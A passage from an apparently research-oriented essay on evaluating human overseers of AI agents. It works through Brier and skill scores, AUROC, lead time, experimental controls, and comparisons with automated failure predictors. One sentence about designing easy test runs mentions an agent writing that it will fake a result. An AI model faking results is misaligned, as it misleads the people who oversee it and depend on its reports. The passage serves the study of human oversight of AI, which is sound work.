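Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of runs, p is the probability of failure the overseer gave, and o is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. An overseer gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. For example, an overseer who believes a run has a 30% chance of failing has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 0%.

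A Brier score means little without a comparison, because somebody who knows only the base rate can do well when failures are rare. A skill score makes the comparison:

skill = 1 − (overseer's Brier score ÷ Brier score for always stating the base rate)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than stating the base rate every time, and a negative number is worse than that.

Suppose an overseer forecasts 200 runs, of which 40 fail. She gives a 0.6 probability of failure to 30 of the runs that fail and 16 of the runs that succeed, and 0.1 to the rest.

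| Her forecast | Outcome | Runs | Squared error per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Failed | 30 | 0.16 | 4.80 |
| 0.6 | Succeeded | 16 | 0.36 | 5.76 |
| 0.1 | Failed | 10 | 0.81 | 8.10 |
| 0.1 | Succeeded | 144 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| All | | 200 | | 20.10 |

Her Brier score is 20.10/200, or 0.1005. Someone who said 0.2 every time would score 0.16, so her skill is 1 − 0.1005/0.16, or about 0.37.

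If each 0.6 counts as a warning, she warned before 30 of the 40 failures, a hit rate of 75%. She also warned before 16 of the 160 successes, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of her 46 warnings, 30 were right, or 65%, which is close to her rating of 0.6. Of the runs she rated at 0.1, 6.5% failed, so she is also quite well calibrated.

Discrimination is the ability to give failures higher probabilities than successes, whatever the exact numbers. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure received a higher probability than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The failure received the higher probability in 67.5% of her pairs and the two tied in 30%, so her AUROC is 0.825.

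When failures become rarer, the share of correct warnings and the skill score can fall even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose only 1% of runs fail and she keeps the same hit and false alarm rates. Her AUROC is still 0.825, but only about 7% of her warnings are right. If she keeps forecasting 0.6 and 0.1, her skill score falls to about −3.8, far worse than if she forecast 1% every time. Even if she adjusts both numbers perfectly to the new base rate, her skill score is only about 0.04. Researchers should therefore use discrimination to compare people across models that fail at different rates, and use the share of correct warnings to judge whether those people would be useful at work.

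A test with a realistic base rate would also take too long. Even with 40 failures, the 95% confidence interval for a 75% hit rate is wide, from about 60% to 86%. If 1% of runs failed, collecting 40 failures would take 4,000 runs, or 200 hours at three minutes each. A practical test therefore needs a higher share of failures than real work has, and participants should know what share to expect. But in the visual search experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare, so a good result on such a test may overstate how well participants would do at work. A few participants could do a longer session with rare failures to check whether it does.

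Lead time comes from the part of the test where participants choose when to warn:

lead time = time the failure begins − time of the first warning

Overseers can be measured by the share of failures they warn about early enough to act, compared with others who have a similar false alarm rate. This is better than average lead time, the time between a warning and the failure, which leaves out missed failures and is longest for a person who warns at the start of every run. Suppose two overseers each warn before 30 of 40 failures, one usually twelve minutes ahead and the other one minute ahead. If checking a warning takes five minutes, only the first can usually finish before the failure.

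### Ruling out other explanations

Measuring forecasts once shows how well people can anticipate failures. To find out whether training or experience made them better, researchers have to rule out other explanations. In *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024) found that training improved hazard perception, with moderate to large effects, but that the studies they reviewed used very different measures. Studies of AI overseers would be easier to compare if they used the same test and controls.

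| Control | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| A group that takes the tests without the training | People improved just by taking the test again |
| New runs in the final test | They remembered particular answers |
| Another test a month later | They learned something but soon forgot it |
| Runs by a new version of the model | They learned only the old version's habits |
| A test with confidence scores and other displays removed | They were relying on the displays |
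| Runs that continue without intervention | Stopping a run hid or changed its outcome |

The researchers should assign people to the trained and untrained groups at random. Comparing existing experts with newcomers would cause the same problem as the age difference in the Chinese driving study, because people who have used agents for months may also be better programmers. The untrained group could spend the same time reading the same transcripts without learning how the runs ended, a comparison that Stringham and colleagues did not include. Any difference between the groups would then show what the feedback added.

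The new runs should include some that resemble a taught failure pattern but succeed. If the lesson was that agents confuse test and live databases, a person who has learned only to react to the word "database" will raise false alarms on these runs. Other runs should fail in ways the lesson never covered, to show whether people became better at anticipating failures in general or learned only the pattern.

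The researchers could repeat the same tasks with the new model version and measure discrimination and calibration separately. If an overseer still discriminates well but her probabilities are consistently too high, her cues still predict failures and she needs only an updated base rate. If her discrimination falls to chance, she has to learn new cues.

A single outcome may be partly luck, so the researchers could resume each run 20 times from the stopping point. If the agent fails in 6 of the 20, the best possible forecast is about 0.3, and even that forecast has an expected Brier score of about 0.21. Without the repeats, the researchers could mistake the agent's unpredictability for a lack of skill in the overseer.

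The test also needs checking. Driving researchers had good reason to expect experienced drivers to score better, because novices crash more often. Nobody has comparable evidence about people who oversee language models. If long-time users scored no better than newcomers, the test might be bad, or experience might not teach the skill. Including a few easy runs could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent writes that it will fake a result, anyone who understands the task should expect a failure. If even experienced developers don't, the test is probably flawed.

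### Forecasts by programs

An overseer's forecasts might beat the base rate and still be unnecessary because a program does better. The test should therefore include automated predictors.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assessors, programs that estimate the probability that a particular model will answer a question correctly, without seeing the model's answer. The researchers converted each question into an embedding and trained simple classifiers on each model's past successes and failures. They tested all 492 pairings of 41 models and 12 kinds of assessor on difficult multiple-choice exam questions.

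Most assessors did little better or worse than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Their predictions were less useful on a different question set from the one used in training. The models included versions of GPT-4o from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models. The overseer in the worked example had an AUROC of 0.825, but she is invented and had seen part of each run. A fair comparison would give the person and the program the same information.

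Pacchiardi and colleagues also measure how useful a forecast is in practice. They reject the questions on which the model seems most likely to fail until its error rate on the rest is acceptably low, and report the share that remains. If the overseer in the example rejected the 46 runs she rated at 0.6, 154 of the 200 would remain, and 6.5% of those would fail. A company that tolerated a 10% failure rate could therefore keep 77% of its runs, but one that tolerated only 5% could keep none, because she gave all the remaining runs the same probability and the company couldn't tell which of them to reject.

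This measure also accounts for the model's own performance. A model that always fails is useless but perfectly predictable, so it would rank first on forecast accuracy alone.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, looked for signs of trouble in how a model processes a question. A model assigns probabilities to the tokens it reads as well as to those it writes. The researchers calculated each token's surprisal:

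surprisal = −log₂(probability of the token)

A token has a surprisal of 3 if its probability is one in eight and 1 if its probability is one in two. The researchers combined surprisal with related measures, such as how uncertain the model was about the next token, and trained small classifiers to predict errors. The classifiers need only the question, so they could warn an overseer before the model writes anything.

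They tested seven models on five sets of questions about figurative language, such as whether a phrase is an idiom or literal. They reported F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overseer in the worked example would score 70. The more flexible classifier, using measures taken over the whole sentence, scored between 71 and 99 for the smallest Llama model. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, four of its five scores were below 34. Focusing the measures on the phrase that might be figurative raised all four, but somebody had to mark that phrase first.

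The high scores are less impressive than they look. On one set of questions, almost every method scored 98.9 for the smallest Llama model. A program that predicted an error every time would get the same score if the model were wrong on about 98% of the questions. F1 scores, like Brier scores, should therefore be compared with the base rate. The method may also work poorly on the best current models, which are far larger than any Mi and colleagues tested.

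Direct comparisons between people and programs are rare. Pacchiardi and colleagues say players of Carlini's GPT-4 forecasting game did only marginally better than random guessing, and suggest comparing assessors with human forecasters in future work. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning to read descriptions of tests and forecast the scores of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Their 140 forecasts were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for always guessing the mean score. GPT-5's forecasts for the same tests had smaller errors.

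That result is about overall scores, so it corresponds to forecasting the base rate for a kind of task. It doesn't show whether the students could have predicted which questions GPT-4 would get wrong. The comparison also used the mean score, which the students didn't have and nobody would know in advance.

### What a person adds to a program

A person can make worse forecasts than a program and still be worth consulting if she notices different things. She may know that a folder with a harmless name holds the only copy of a customer's records, which the program can't learn from the transcript. To test this, researchers could compare her judgments on runs that the program rates as equally likely to fail. Suppose it gives each of 100 runs a 20% chance of failure, and 20 of them fail. Without seeing the program's forecast, the overseer doubts 25 of these runs, of which 12 fail. That is 48%,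 compared with 11% of the other 75, so she has added a lot of information. If only 5 of her 25 (20%) had failed, she would have added none.

The overseer should make her own forecast before seeing the program's. If she changes it afterwards, the researchers can score both versions to see whether the change helped.

### Why team accuracy can hide the skill

As the exam lessons suggested, people can learn where a model fails without getting more answers right with its help. Team accuracy, the share of tasks that a person and an AI system get right together, also depends on what happens to tasks where the person doubts the AI.

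Suppose the overseer in the worked example redoes the 46 tasks she expects the agent to fail and gets 16 of them (35%) right. The agent would also have got 16 of them right, so the team completes 160 of the 200 tasks correctly, the same number as the agent alone.

If she passes the same 46 tasks to a specialist who gets 90% right, the team gets about 185 tasks right, or 92.5%, even though her forecasts are the same. If she had instead picked 46 tasks at random and redone them herself, the team would have got about 139 right, so matching the agent's accuracy took some skill.

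Team accuracy can also rise when anticipation doesn't improve. If the overseer takes a programming course and then succeeds on 70% of the tasks she redoes, the team gets about 176 right instead of 160. But she still doubts the same 46 tasks, and 16 of those doubts are false alarms.
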